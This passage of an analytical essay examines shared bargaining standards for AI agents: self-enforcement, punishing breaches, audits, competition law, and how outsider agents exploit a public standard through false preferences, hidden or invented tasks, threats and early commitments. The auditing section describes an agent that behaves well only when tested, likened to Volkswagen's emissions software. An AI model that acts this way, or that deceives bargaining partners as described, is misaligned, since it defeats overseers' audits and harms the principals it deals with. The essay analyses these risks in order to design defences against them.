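Today's language models may concede too readily to deter anyone from breaking the agreement. In Liang and Xu's experiment, every negotiation between different providers' models ended in a deal. Suppose B responds to A's demand for 8.4 by haggling, and they settle halfway between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals, with 7.6 for A and 3.15 for B. A then does better than under the standard if such talks succeed more than about 89% of the time.

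Adherents would therefore have to be stricter than current models. But a user whose agent turns down 2.9 gets nothing, while everyone who bargains with A's agents later benefits, so each user would prefer that someone else's agent do the refusing.

Repeated dealings also let a developer hold out for a different standard, and whether this works depends on who can wait longer. Suppose each company values every deal at 99.9% of the one before it. Under a Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, A would forgo up to 211 deals if this moved both sides permanently to the Nash solution. B would forgo only 158 before accepting 2.9 for good. If both know this, B has little reason to resist at all.

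A Nash standard is more stable in this example. A would hold out up to 164 times for the utilitarian solution, but B would resist up to 322 times. If B held out for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead, A could outlast it. These results assume both companies are equally patient. A company with more cash or fewer urgent deals could outlast one that would otherwise win.

Customers may also want to pay for tougher agents. If a company is always in A's position and 90% of its partners give way, demanding 8.4 in each of 1,000 deals brings it 7,560 instead of 6,800. A developer that offers such an agent could attract customers from developers that keep to the standard. Partners might eventually become stricter with all of that developer's agents, but most of the loss would fall on its other customers. The demand for tougher agents would probably come from businesses, since the people in Project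 Deal didn't notice when their agents got worse terms.

Torges adds that the theory treats each developer as a single actor whose preferences never change. In practice, a company may sign an agreement and then balk at the immediate sacrifices it requires, or new leaders may care less about a promise their predecessors made.

### People who abandon a rule they chose

In *When Norms are Abandoned*, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) tested whether people keep to a rule after learning what it gives them. They asked 114 students in Japan to choose one of three rules for dividing money. The students then did a task that determined how much each would contribute to a shared pot. They had a new partner in each of eight rounds, and the better performer in each pair contributed more.

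Suppose the two students contribute 400 and 100 yen and the pot grows to 2,000. Equal division gives each 1,000. Equal gain returns the contributions and splits the remaining 1,500, so they get 1,150 and 850. Proportional division gives them 1,600 and 400. If they failed to agree, each kept only their own contribution, so the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions all give the equal-gain split.

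When two students had chosen the same rule, either could still reject its result and reopen bargaining. Individuals kept to their rule 74% of the time, but because one person could reopen the division, 48% of these pairs ended up bargaining anyway. A standard that most developers respect could break down almost as often if any one party can reopen it.

The students who broke the agreement were usually the ones it disfavoured. Under equal division, the higher contributor started every renegotiation. Under proportional division, the lower contributor started 42 of 43. About 90% of the students who had chosen proportional division and then contributed only 100 yen rejected the result. Under equal gain, there was no such pattern: higher contributors started 23 renegotiations and lower contributors started 21.

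The students also reopened bargaining more often when failure was less likely. They did so 20% of the time when they would have to make a single demand without talking, 25% when they could talk first, and 35% when they could exchange offers freely for three minutes. Free bargaining had the highest rate of agreement. This fits the self-enforcement argument, which relies on clashes leaving the parties worse off, and it suggests that agents that are good at rescuing failed negotiations will be more tempted to reopen bargaining.

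The experiment had no penalty for breaking an agreement, and partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Companies that deal with each other for years have more reason to keep their word, but they also have more money at stake when a rule turns out to disfavour them.

### Punishing a breach

When self-enforcement is too weak, agents can punish breaches. Clifton suggests that developers choose learning algorithms that jointly maximise a shared welfare function and punish any departure from that plan. A commenter on Clifton's post described this as the developers agreeing that they are "licensed" to punish. Without such a licence, an agent that suddenly refuses to deal could look like an aggressor and provoke retaliation. If both sides accepted the penalty in advance, each knows what it is for and when it will end.

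Stastny and colleagues include punishment in their definition of a norm. A norm specifies how each agent should behave, how it judges whether the other has departed from this behaviour, and how it responds to a departure.

Suppose a Kalai-Smorodinsky standard gives A 6.8 from each deal, but A breaches it once and takes 8.4, a gain of 1.6. If B responds to a detected breach by refusing the next deal, A loses 6.8, which is enough to deter A if B detects breaches more than about 24% of the time. If B refuses the next five deals, a detection rate of 5% is enough. But B also loses 3.4 each time it refuses, or 17 over five deals. When detection is poor, punishment has to last longer, so the wronged side loses more by punishing.

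A less damaging penalty is to keep trading, but on worse terms for the offender. The standard could require A to accept the egalitarian division, (4.1, 4.1), in its next three deals with B. A loses 2.7 in each of these deals, so the penalty deters A if B detects more than about 20% of breaches. B is more likely to carry out this punishment because it gains 0.7 from each deal instead of losing 3.4. But that gain also gives B a reason to accuse A falsely, so somebody other than B would have to decide whether a breach occurred.

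Honest mistakes are a problem under either penalty. Two agents that both follow the agreement may still make incompatible demands because they use different inputs, such as different values for an outside offer. Suppose this mismatch looks like a breach in 2% of deals, and each apparent breach leads to five refusals. The agents then lose about 9% of their deals even though neither has cheated.

Stastny and colleagues built tit-for-tat agents that switch between welfare functions. These agents avoid some of these mistakes by first checking whether a partner is following a different rule. This helps when there are several acceptable rules, but it gives cheaters an excuse. If the standard is Kalai-Smorodinsky, an agent that demands 8.4 can claim to be sincerely following the Nash solution. With a single agreed rule, an agent could treat the use of any other rule as a breach and be lenient only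 in disputes about the inputs. It could ask for the other side's figures before it punishes, and refer the dispute to a person or an arbitrator if the figures don't match.

Punishment also has to reach whoever caused the breach. If a customer instructed a developer's agent to overreach, refusing to deal with any of that developer's agents would mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

### Finding out which rule an agent follows

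A trained model's bargaining rule may be only implicit, so auditors have to infer it from what the agent does. Experiments like Liang and Xu's are close to what an audit would require.

An auditor could give the agent asymmetric problems with known payoffs and base further tests on the axioms. In the running example, the auditor could remove every deal that gives A more than 8.4. An agent in A's position that follows the Nash solution should still demand 8.4, while one that follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution should lower its demand from 6.8 to about 6.0. The auditor could also double B's numbers and check that neither agent changes the deal it proposes.

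Large departures from the agreement are much easier to detect than small ones. Suppose an agent's share varies from one negotiation to the next with a standard deviation of 2. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of accusing an innocent developer and wants a 90% chance of catching a guilty one needs about 14 negotiations to tell an average share of 6.8 from one of 8.4. To detect an agent that takes only 0.1 too much on average, the auditor needs more than 3,400. A laboratory may be able to run that many negotiations between language models, since each takes little compute. Collecting that many is harder with real deals, where the payoffs differ each time and the auditor may not know them.

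An agent could also behave well only when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this, with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A developer could do the same deliberately, or a model could learn on its own to tell simple test problems from real contracts. Auditors would therefore need to sample real negotiations, with the principals' permission, as well as run their own tests.

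The company that deploys an agent can change its behaviour without the developer's help. It can tell the agent to be patient, as the companies in Liang and Xu's setting could, or to accept nothing below a certain amount. A certificate for the model alone therefore proves little about how the deployed agent will behave. The auditor would have to certify the model together with its instructions, and test both again when either changes.

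Developers could move the formula into a separate program that instructions can't alter, such as the shared bargaining module Torges mentions. The deploying company would still supply the payoffs, and could get a larger share by exaggerating its outside offer. Checks on the messages between agents would not catch this, because the offers would follow the agreed form. An auditor could ask for evidence of the outside offer after the deal, and occasional checks with a large penalty for exaggerating might be enough.

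### Standards bodies, tests and a joint system

Torges discusses several ways for developers to coordinate. They differ in how much they cost and how easily a developer can back out.

| Arrangement | Main cost | How easily a developer can back out |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Negotiating and maintaining detailed rules | Easily, by retraining its agents or leaving |
| Joint tournament | Running shared tests and giving rivals access to agents | Very easily, unless it has also promised to keep the tested behaviour |
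| Pre-release tests against existing agents | Secure testing, and delays to releases | With difficulty before release if tests are compulsory, more easily afterwards |
| Single joint system | Merging teams, ownership and control | With great difficulty once the system is built |

One advantage of a standards body is that developers can negotiate over several issues at once. Moving from the Kalai-Smorodinsky to the Nash solution gives A 1.6 more and B 0.5 less, so B's developer might accept the Nash solution in exchange for something it wants elsewhere, such as a favourable rule on outside offers. Enforcement takes little effort if the standard really is self-enforcing. Adding another developer also takes little effort.

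Tournaments would let developers discover incompatibilities between their agents, even if the developers had never discussed bargaining solutions. But tournaments would not commit developers to anything, since a developer could change its agents the next day. Agents might also learn to cooperate only with the partners they met in tournaments.

Compulsory tests before release would put more pressure on developers, because an agent that clashed with existing ones could not enter the market. But they favour whichever developer releases first, as discussed earlier under timing, and can lock in a poor rule. The tests also need to continue after release, since an update or a new prompt can make an agent that passed clash with others.

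Developers that take part in a joint system have no bargaining rule to enforce among themselves. Torges thinks a joint system is preferable for preventing conflict, partly because backing out would be much harder. Developers would still have to agree on who owns the system and how it balances their goals, and then on how to run it. Reaching these agreements quickly gets harder as more developers join.

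There is some historical evidence that companies and governments prefer the cheaper option. Torges knows of no case in which rivals built a single system purely to solve a coordination problem. Countries shared the costs of CERN, the International Space Station and the supersonic airliner Concorde, but mainly because they needed each other's money or expertise. Training costs could lead AI developers to build a joint system for similar reasons. One reader of Clifton's post argued that having many separate agents instead of a joint system avoids a single point of failure and keeps any one principal from gaining too much power.

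A standards body with regular tests seems the most realistic choice for ordinary commerce, where a breach does little harm and developers can correct it. The case for a joint system is stronger when a single conflict could be catastrophic, because punishment afterwards would come too late. Torges expects developers to overcome the obstacles to a joint system only if they are few in number, are not governments, and take the danger seriously.

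### The accords of 2026

Two recent agreements bring developers together, though neither is known to include a commitment on bargaining. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls on each model, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, but not how one company's agents divide gains with another's.

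The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and they could raise a shared bargaining solution at those meetings. The outside auditors could also test bargaining if the companies asked them to. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves".

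The Paris Call followed in November. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed and promised to have mechanisms for shutting systems down. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power. A shutdown mechanism could stop an agent in the middle of a dangerous dispute, but it would not determine which terms the agent should accept.

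Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. A bargaining standard adopted under either agreement would therefore leave out at least one major developer.

### How competition law limits the agreement

Competing developers that agree on how their AI agents will divide gains may be breaking antitrust law, even if they mean to prevent conflict. Torges left open how much coordination the law would allow. The legal risk depends largely on what the agents are bargaining about.

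In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, and judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that competitors who agree on a pricing formula are fixing prices, even if they don't name a figure. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court ruled against doctors who had agreed on maximum fees.

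Unlike these defendants, AI developers usually don't sell the goods that their agents trade, and a shared bargaining solution would not set the price of the agents themselves. The greater danger is that competing sellers could use agents with the same rule and compete less on price. In a related 2024 case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, the US Justice Department alleged that landlords shared private data through the software and used its recommendations to align their rents.

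Whether a bargaining standard weakens competition depends partly on how it treats outside offers. Suppose A sells to B under a Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, and a rival seller makes B an offer worth 2.5. If agents measure gains from that offer, it raises B's payoff from 3.4 to 3.9. If they treat it only as the minimum B must receive, B still gets 3.4. Treating the offer as a minimum is closer to how people bargain in the laboratory, but it could be harder to defend before a competition authority.

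American law gives some protection to standard-setting. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts weigh the benefits and harms of a standards body's work, and a body that has notified the authorities faces lower damages. But the act does not protect the companies that take part, and it excludes agreements that set or restrain prices. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

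The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that directly or indirectly fix prices or other trading conditions. An agreement is exempt if the companies show that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition.

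The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also contain a safe harbour for standards. A standard normally qualifies if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The safe harbour would probably protect a shared message format. A formula that determines prices is riskier, because the guidelines treat standard contract terms that directly influence prices as a serious restriction of competition.

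Companies can be found to have colluded without ever meeting. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system had told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a cartel unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Businesses that knowingly use agents with a common pricing rule might face a similar argument.

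The European safe harbour also conflicts with strong enforcement, because it protects only standards that companies are free to ignore. A standard meets this condition if it relies on each developer's own interest in avoiding clashes. Requiring every adherent to stop dealing with anyone who breaks the rule looks more like a boycott, which is itself a competition problem. Developers may therefore face less legal risk if each company decides separately how its agents respond to a breach, although uncoordinated responses are more likely to cause the mistaken punishments that the standard should prevent.

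A joint system would avoid an agreement on prices between separate agents, but authorities could review it as a merger or joint venture. If all the leading developers took part, they would have to explain why the safety benefits justified ending competition between them. A standard limited to severe conflicts, such as those where agents might damage infrastructure or use weapons, would probably raise the fewest objections. It would leave prices to the market and cover only cases where both sides, and everyone else, are better off if the agents agree.

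## How outsiders can exploit a known standard

Once a bargaining rule is public, developers who never agreed to it can work out what its followers will accept. They can then build agents that don't follow the standard (outsiders) to exploit agents that do (adherents). An outsider might lie about its preferences, hide relevant facts, make threats, or commit to demanding a large share before talks begin. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, argue that stability matters most in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with new goals and strategies. They look for rules that each newcomer does best by following.

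### False preferences

Because the Nash solution favours the side that is less afraid of risk, a cautious agent has a reason to hide its caution. Suppose two agents divide one unit of a good. As in the earlier $100 example, the first agent's payoff is the square root of its share, and the second's is equal to its share. The Nash solution then gives the first agent one third. But if the first agent claims that its payoff is also equal to its share, it gets one half. Its true payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.71, while the honest agent's falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

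This example simplifies one in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003). *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) reports that Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian (1979) showed more generally that, under the Nash solution, each side does best to claim to be as unafraid of risk as it plausibly can, whatever the other side claims. When the two sides divide a single good, both claim that their payoff equals their share, and they split the good equally.

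The lie therefore leads to the same equal split as measuring both payoffs in money, and many people would call that split fair. The honest agent loses only what it would have gained from the other agent's caution.

Developers should not let agents describe their attitude to risk freely, though. Gómez shows that if agents may also claim to enjoy risk, the cautious agent could receive anywhere from a quarter to half of the good. The Nash solution always gives each side at least half of the maximum payoff it reports. The second agent could therefore claim that three quarters of the good is worth only half as much to it as the whole, and any agreed division would then have to give it at least three quarters. In Gómez's model, a coin toss for the whole good settles claims that can't be reconciled. The cautious agent values that toss no more than a guaranteed quarter, so it may as well accept the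 quarter. Whichever agent commits to its claim first has the advantage.

When there are several goods, an agent can also lie about which ones it prefers. In the two-good example from the test of negotiation templates, A values the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and B's values are the reverse. If both are honest, each gets all 100 units of its favourite good, which is worth 200 to it. But if A claims to value the second good almost twice as much as the first, it gets all of the first good and nearly 25 units of the second. A's true payoff is then nearly 225, and B's is only slightly above 150.

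B can protect itself by lying too. If B claims to value both goods equally, the Nash solution guarantees it half of its reported maximum, or 100 units in total. That leaves at most 100 units for A, which does best by taking all of the first good. If A also claims equal values, many divisions tie, and the agents can choose the one that gives each of them a value of 200.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved a general version of this result for a class of solutions that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. When both agents are free to lie about their preferences, the equilibrium outcomes include every division that would result if they had equal budgets and bought what they truly preferred at prices that match supply to demand. Neither agent would prefer the other's share of such a division, since it could have bought that share instead.

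Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to many other rules, and suggests that a planner could secure these fair divisions by letting agents report only a fixed value per unit of each good. But when agents share the cost of something they all use, lying can lead to some wasteful equilibria even with this restriction, unless the agents' preferences meet further conditions.

These results also assume that both sides lie skilfully. An adherent that must always tell the truth gets about 150 in the example, while the outsider gets 225. The standard could require honesty only between adherents and let them make protective claims, like B's, when dealing with outsiders.

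### Hidden and invented tasks

An outsider can also lie about its circumstances. In an example from the 1993 lecture on automated negotiation, two agents deliver letters along a circular route and then return to the post office. Each would have to travel 8 units to deliver its own letters, but one agent could deliver all the letters in an 8-unit circuit. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes, and each expects to travel 4 units.

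Now suppose the first agent hides a letter for a nearby address. Delivering its other letter would take a trip of only 6 units, so the agent appears to have no reason to accept a full circuit. The only deal left is for the second agent to deliver all the letters it knows about. The first agent then secretly delivers the hidden letter, travelling 2 units.

A weighted lottery removes the advantage of hiding the letter. If the liar makes the full circuit with probability p, it appears to save 6 − 8p units, and the second agent saves 8p. The product of these savings is largest when p is 3/8. The liar therefore travels 8 units with probability 3/8, and otherwise travels 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. On average it travels 4.25 units, slightly more than if it had been honest.

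An agent can also invent a task. Suppose both agents have letters for the same two addresses, one near and one far. One agent claims to have an extra letter for somewhere beyond the near address, so that it seems natural for that agent to take the near one. This lie backfires if a lottery decides who delivers everything. An agent that appears to start with more work appears to gain more from a deal, so the rule requires more of it in return, and the liar has a 3/4 chance of making all the deliveries. Even if the liar loses nothing, it may have to hand over the letter it invented, which lets the other agent catch and punish it.

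A decoy is harder to catch because the agent can create the pointless task it claimed to have, for example by writing a junk letter on the spot. The table shows when each lie can benefit the agent telling it if agents use an all-or-nothing lottery, in which a weighted coin decides who does all the tasks.

| Type of problem | Example | Hidden task | Invented task | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Delivering letters and returning to the post office | Never pays | Doesn't pay if the penalty is high enough | Can pay |
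| In addition, a new task never adds more cost to a larger workload than to a smaller one it contains | Sharing searches of a database | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Some problems fit neither row of the table, so its guarantees don't cover them. For example, if couriers don't have to return to the post office, two deliveries in opposite directions might require 1 unit of travel each for separate couriers but 3 units for one courier, who has to double back.

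Companies may also dislike the remedy because it carries a 3/8 chance of doing both sides' work. A firm with thousands of small jobs can accept that risk because the outcomes average out, but a firm negotiating one large contract might not.

Lies are harder to prevent when one agent's actions can get in the other's way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars at an intersection. Each driver can tell from the other's lane where the other wants to go, but not how much the other cares about getting there quickly. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared a strict and a tolerant way of handling what agents claim about such private values, and found the strict one more stable but less efficient.

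Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem states that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) avoids this limit by considering only cases where someone can assess the players' actual abilities or payoffs. A bargaining standard could also avoid it when claims can be checked against records, such as delivery logs or invoices, but not when a claim is about how much a principal wants something.

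### Threats and the disagreement point

An outsider can also improve its position without lying, by making failure worse for the other side. In 1953, Nash extended his theory to cover threats. Each side first chooses what it would do if the talks failed. These choices set the disagreement point, and the Nash solution then divides the gains above that point. Both sides choose their threats with the final division in mind, and neither has to carry them out if they reach a deal.

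Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor chooses either the beach, which has 200 customers, or the airport, which has 80. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. The table gives their daily profits, with the first vendor's listed first.

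| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First vendor at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second earns $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if only the first vendor went to the beach. If the vendors can pay each other, Nash's method splits the extra $280 equally, which gives them $440 and $240.

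Kalai and Kalai call this division the coco value, because it separates the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. Each vendor starts with $340, half of the best total. The vendors then play an imaginary contest over half the difference between their profits. The first vendor wins $100 from the second in this contest, so the first gets $440 and the second gets $240. When the players can make binding agreements and pay each other, the main theories of bargaining with threats all lead to this value.

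The coco value therefore rewards threats. Suppose the second vendor could also block the road, so that neither sold anything. The contest would then end in a draw, and each vendor would get $340. The second vendor would gain $100 a day from a threat that would cost it $100 to carry out. One of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, that a new option can never reduce a player's value, requires this kind of result. They think an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options. That is reasonable when the options are useful, but not when they only do damage.

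A 2022 proposal called the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction") is meant to give threats less weight. It averages the outcomes of two cases, one with each side moving first. If the first vendor starts, it takes the beach. The second vendor would earn $100 by joining it there, so the first pays it just enough to bring its earnings at the airport to $100, and keeps $580. If the second vendor starts, it also takes the beach. The first vendor could earn $300 there, so the second pays it to go to the airport, which would leave the second with $140. The first vendor then suggests swapping places, guarantees the second its $140, and keeps $540. On average, the first vendor gets $560 and the second gets $120.

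The next table compares the two values when the second vendor can make a threat.

| | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 440, 240 | 560, 120 |
| Second vendor can block the road | 340, 340 | 560, 120 |
| Second vendor can go to the beach and block the road only if the first goes there too | 360, 320 | 530, 150 |

The simple road block has no effect on the ROSE value, because it doesn't help the second vendor extract any payment. The conditional threat still earns the second vendor $30, because it leaves the first vendor with no good choice except the airport. The ROSE value therefore reduces the reward for threats but doesn't remove it. Even when nobody makes a threat, the ROSE value gives the second vendor half as much as the coco value does. When agents can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, so the agents would have to bargain again over which to use.

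A simpler reply is to use the peaceful baseline described earlier, which here could be both vendors at the beach, whether or not either can block the road. The hard part is deciding which actions count as threats, since going to the beach also hurts the other vendor. One commenter on an online essay about threats suggested asking whether carrying out the action would leave the threatener worse off than never having made the threat. By this test, repossessing a house after missed mortgage payments is not a threat, because the lender would want to do it anyway. Going to the beach is not a threat for the same reason, but blocking the road is.

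### Committing first to a larger demand

If A's developer makes its agents unable to accept less than 8.4, then B, an adherent of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, must choose between 2.9 and nothing. Accepting 2.9 rewards the commitment, and refusing it leaves both sides without a deal.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a middle course in which an agent may accept less than its fair share, but only if the other side also ends up with less than its own fair share. Suppose an agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, its partner thinks (11, 13) is fair, and each gets 8 without a deal. The agent should refuse (11, 13), since accepting it would reward partners for having convenient ideas about fairness. It can accept (10, 11), because the partner would have done better by agreeing to (12,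 12).

Yudkowsky later added probabilities to the idea in a work of fiction, and *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applied it to threats more generally. Suppose two people are splitting $10, and one offers the other $4 and would keep $6. If $5 each is fair, the other person should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an equal split.

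In the running example, B should accept a demand with a probability just below 6.8 divided by that demand. The table shows the results for three demands A could make.

| A demands | B would get | B accepts just under | A expects just under | B expects about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | 3.15 | 89% | 6.8 | 2.82 |
| 8.4 | 2.9 | 81% | 6.8 | 2.35 |
| 9.9 | 2.1 | 69% | 6.8 | 1.44 |

B does much better than if it always refused, and A gains nothing by asking for more than the standard allows. B still gets about 1.05 less than the 3.4 it would get from an adherent that asked for 6.8.

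The deterrent is weak if B accepts as often as the rule permits, because A loses almost nothing by demanding 8.4. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that an agent with nothing at stake might choose whatever hurts the other side most. A developer might also overestimate how often B accepts. B can leave a margin by accepting only 75% of the time, which lowers A's expected payoff to 6.3 and B's to about 2.2.

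B's refusal also has to be final. If A can demand 8.4 and lower its demand to 6.8 whenever B refuses, A expects about 8.1. Samin suggests that B reject early demands outright and use the lottery only for the other side's last offer. But people sometimes have good reasons to improve an offer, for example when their alternative turns out worse than they hoped. A commenter on Samin's essay doubted that any rule could allow for such cases without also being open to exploitation.

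An outsider whose demand is refused may be able to try someone else. Yudkowsky warned that an agent must account for the other side's alternatives, including the chance to get the same offer from someone else. Suppose A can keep demanding 8.4 from different adherents until one accepts, and loses 1 to delay with each refusal. To make this unprofitable, each adherent would have to accept less than about 38% of the time. Adherents could share a record of refused demands, so that an outsider can't start afresh with each of them.

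B must also know A's payoffs to calculate the right probability. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about those payoffs never to give in. This protects the agent from exploitation but causes large losses when the other side's demand is honest.

In a serious conflict, even a small chance of refusing to give in could be disastrous. Samin gives a version of Chicken in which a fair agreement is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, and each driver gets −100 in a crash. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the one who refuses worse off, on average, than under the fair agreement. This is far better than never swerving, but if a driver has already committed to going straight, there is still a 3% chance of a crash.

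Samin argues that capable agents would foresee this and not make such commitments. Another commenter objected that if B can commit to refusing regardless of what A does, A can equally commit to its demand regardless of B's policy, and the theory doesn't settle whose commitment comes first. A published standard helps because B's developer can announce the policy before any outsider has chosen its demand, but it doesn't help against an outsider whose developer ignores the announcement.

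### Certified partners

Adherents could avoid many of these problems by applying the standard only to agents with a certificate. An agent would present its certificate at the start of a negotiation, and its partner would check that the certificate is genuine and still valid. The certificate would have to cover the model and its instructions together, for the reasons discussed under auditing, and the issuer would need a quick way to withdraw it after a breach.

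The standard should also come with a shared record of what each side demanded. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a player who claims resources and another who observes the claim imperfectly, then accepts or contests it. Even when both know each other's preferences, some risk of conflict remains, and it rises as the observations get noisier. If the players deal repeatedly, the second can deter aggressive claims when both see the same evidence, but deterrence may be impossible when only the second player sees it.

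The effect on outsiders depends on how adherents treat agents without a certificate. The table shows three ways they might treat an honest outsider that asks for 6.8 and a demanding one that asks for 8.4. A's average payoff comes first.

| How B treats an uncertified A | Honest outsider | Demanding outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Accepts excessive demands with a limited probability | 6.8, 3.4 | Just under 6.8, about 2.35 |
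| Haggles and meets it halfway | 6.8, 3.4 | 7.6, 3.15 |

Refusing to deal with any uncertified agent gives developers a strong reason to join once most potential partners are adherents. Before then, the main effect is that adherents lose business. Refusal also punishes honest outsiders as harshly as aggressive ones, and could look like the kind of boycott that competition authorities object to. If adherents haggle with outsiders instead, a demanding outsider does better than a developer that joins.

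Limiting the probability of acceptance seems the best of the three for ordinary commerce. The limit depends on what an agent demands rather than who built it, so an honest outsider loses nothing as long as both sides agree on the payoffs.

A certificate would still be useful when they don't agree. Suppose A has a real outside offer worth 4, and the standard measures gains from outside offers. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives A about 8.3, but without a certificate A might be unable to prove its offer exists, and would then get only 6.8. If certification cost as much as 1,000 units of payoff, A's developer would need almost 700 such deals with adherents to recover the cost. If only one in ten of A's partners were adherents, the developer would need almost 7,000 deals in total.

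A large company could recover the cost in days, while a small one might never recover it. The certificate would then protect established developers from new competitors, even if nobody intended it to. The standards body could reduce this effect by charging per deal, or by letting an uncertified agent prove a single claim, such as an outside offer, without a full audit. Treating outside offers only as a minimum would also help, because A would get 6.8 with or without proof of its offer.

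Developers that release their models for anyone to download can't vouch for what other people do with them, so a company that runs an agent built on such a model would have to apply for the certificate itself.

### How many outsiders a standard can survive

Even if each outsider gains little, a large enough group of them could change what adherents do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that a committed minority can have this effect among language models. In their experiments, agents met in pairs and earned rewards for choosing the same name, and groups settled on a shared name without central direction. A minority that always used a different name could then convert everyone else, though the size needed varied widely between models.

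Names are easier to change than shares, because agents earn the same whichever name they agree on, while in bargaining one side loses by switching. Suppose each agent makes a single demand without seeing the other's, and B agents can't tell which A agents are outsiders. Under a Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, a B agent that demands 3.4 gets nothing from outsiders that insist on 8.4. If it demands 2.9 instead, it gets a deal with every A agent. The lower demand earns more on average once about 15% of A agents are outsiders.

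The table below gives the corresponding limits for all four solutions, assuming that outsiders demand what they would get at the next corner of the frontier in their favour.

| Standard | Share of A agents that would make B give way | Share of B agents that would make A give way |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 17% | Never |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 15% | 40% |
| Nash | 28% | 19% |
| Utilitarian | Never | 15% |

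The Nash solution is the hardest to overturn, since outsiders on either side would have to make up at least 19% of the agents on their side, but the lowest limits for the other solutions are only slightly lower. Outsiders who demand more are easier to resist. If outsiders on side A demanded 9.9 under a Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, B would refuse until they made up 38% of A agents.

Outsiders who make modest demands are more dangerous. B would do better to give way to a demand of only 7.0 once about 2% of A agents made it. Other A agents could then raise their demands to 7.0, and a new group could ask for slightly more. An agent that takes its share from a separate bargaining module wouldn't drift in this way, but one that keeps learning from its recent deals might.

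The standard is much more robust if B can see a demand before answering. B can then ask every A agent for 3.4 and accept demands of 8.4 only 81% of the time. With 10% outsiders, B's average falls from 3.4 to about 3.3. Switching to the Nash solution for everyone would be better for B only if outsiders made up more than about 47% of A agents.

This limit assumes that B's developer keeps to its policy of sometimes refusing, despite the temptation to let other developers refuse instead. That temptation is greatest for a small company that rarely meets the same partner twice.

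The share of outsiders may also change suddenly. Customers can choose among only a few leading developers, so the share could pass these limits in one release if a single company left the standard or shipped a more demanding model.
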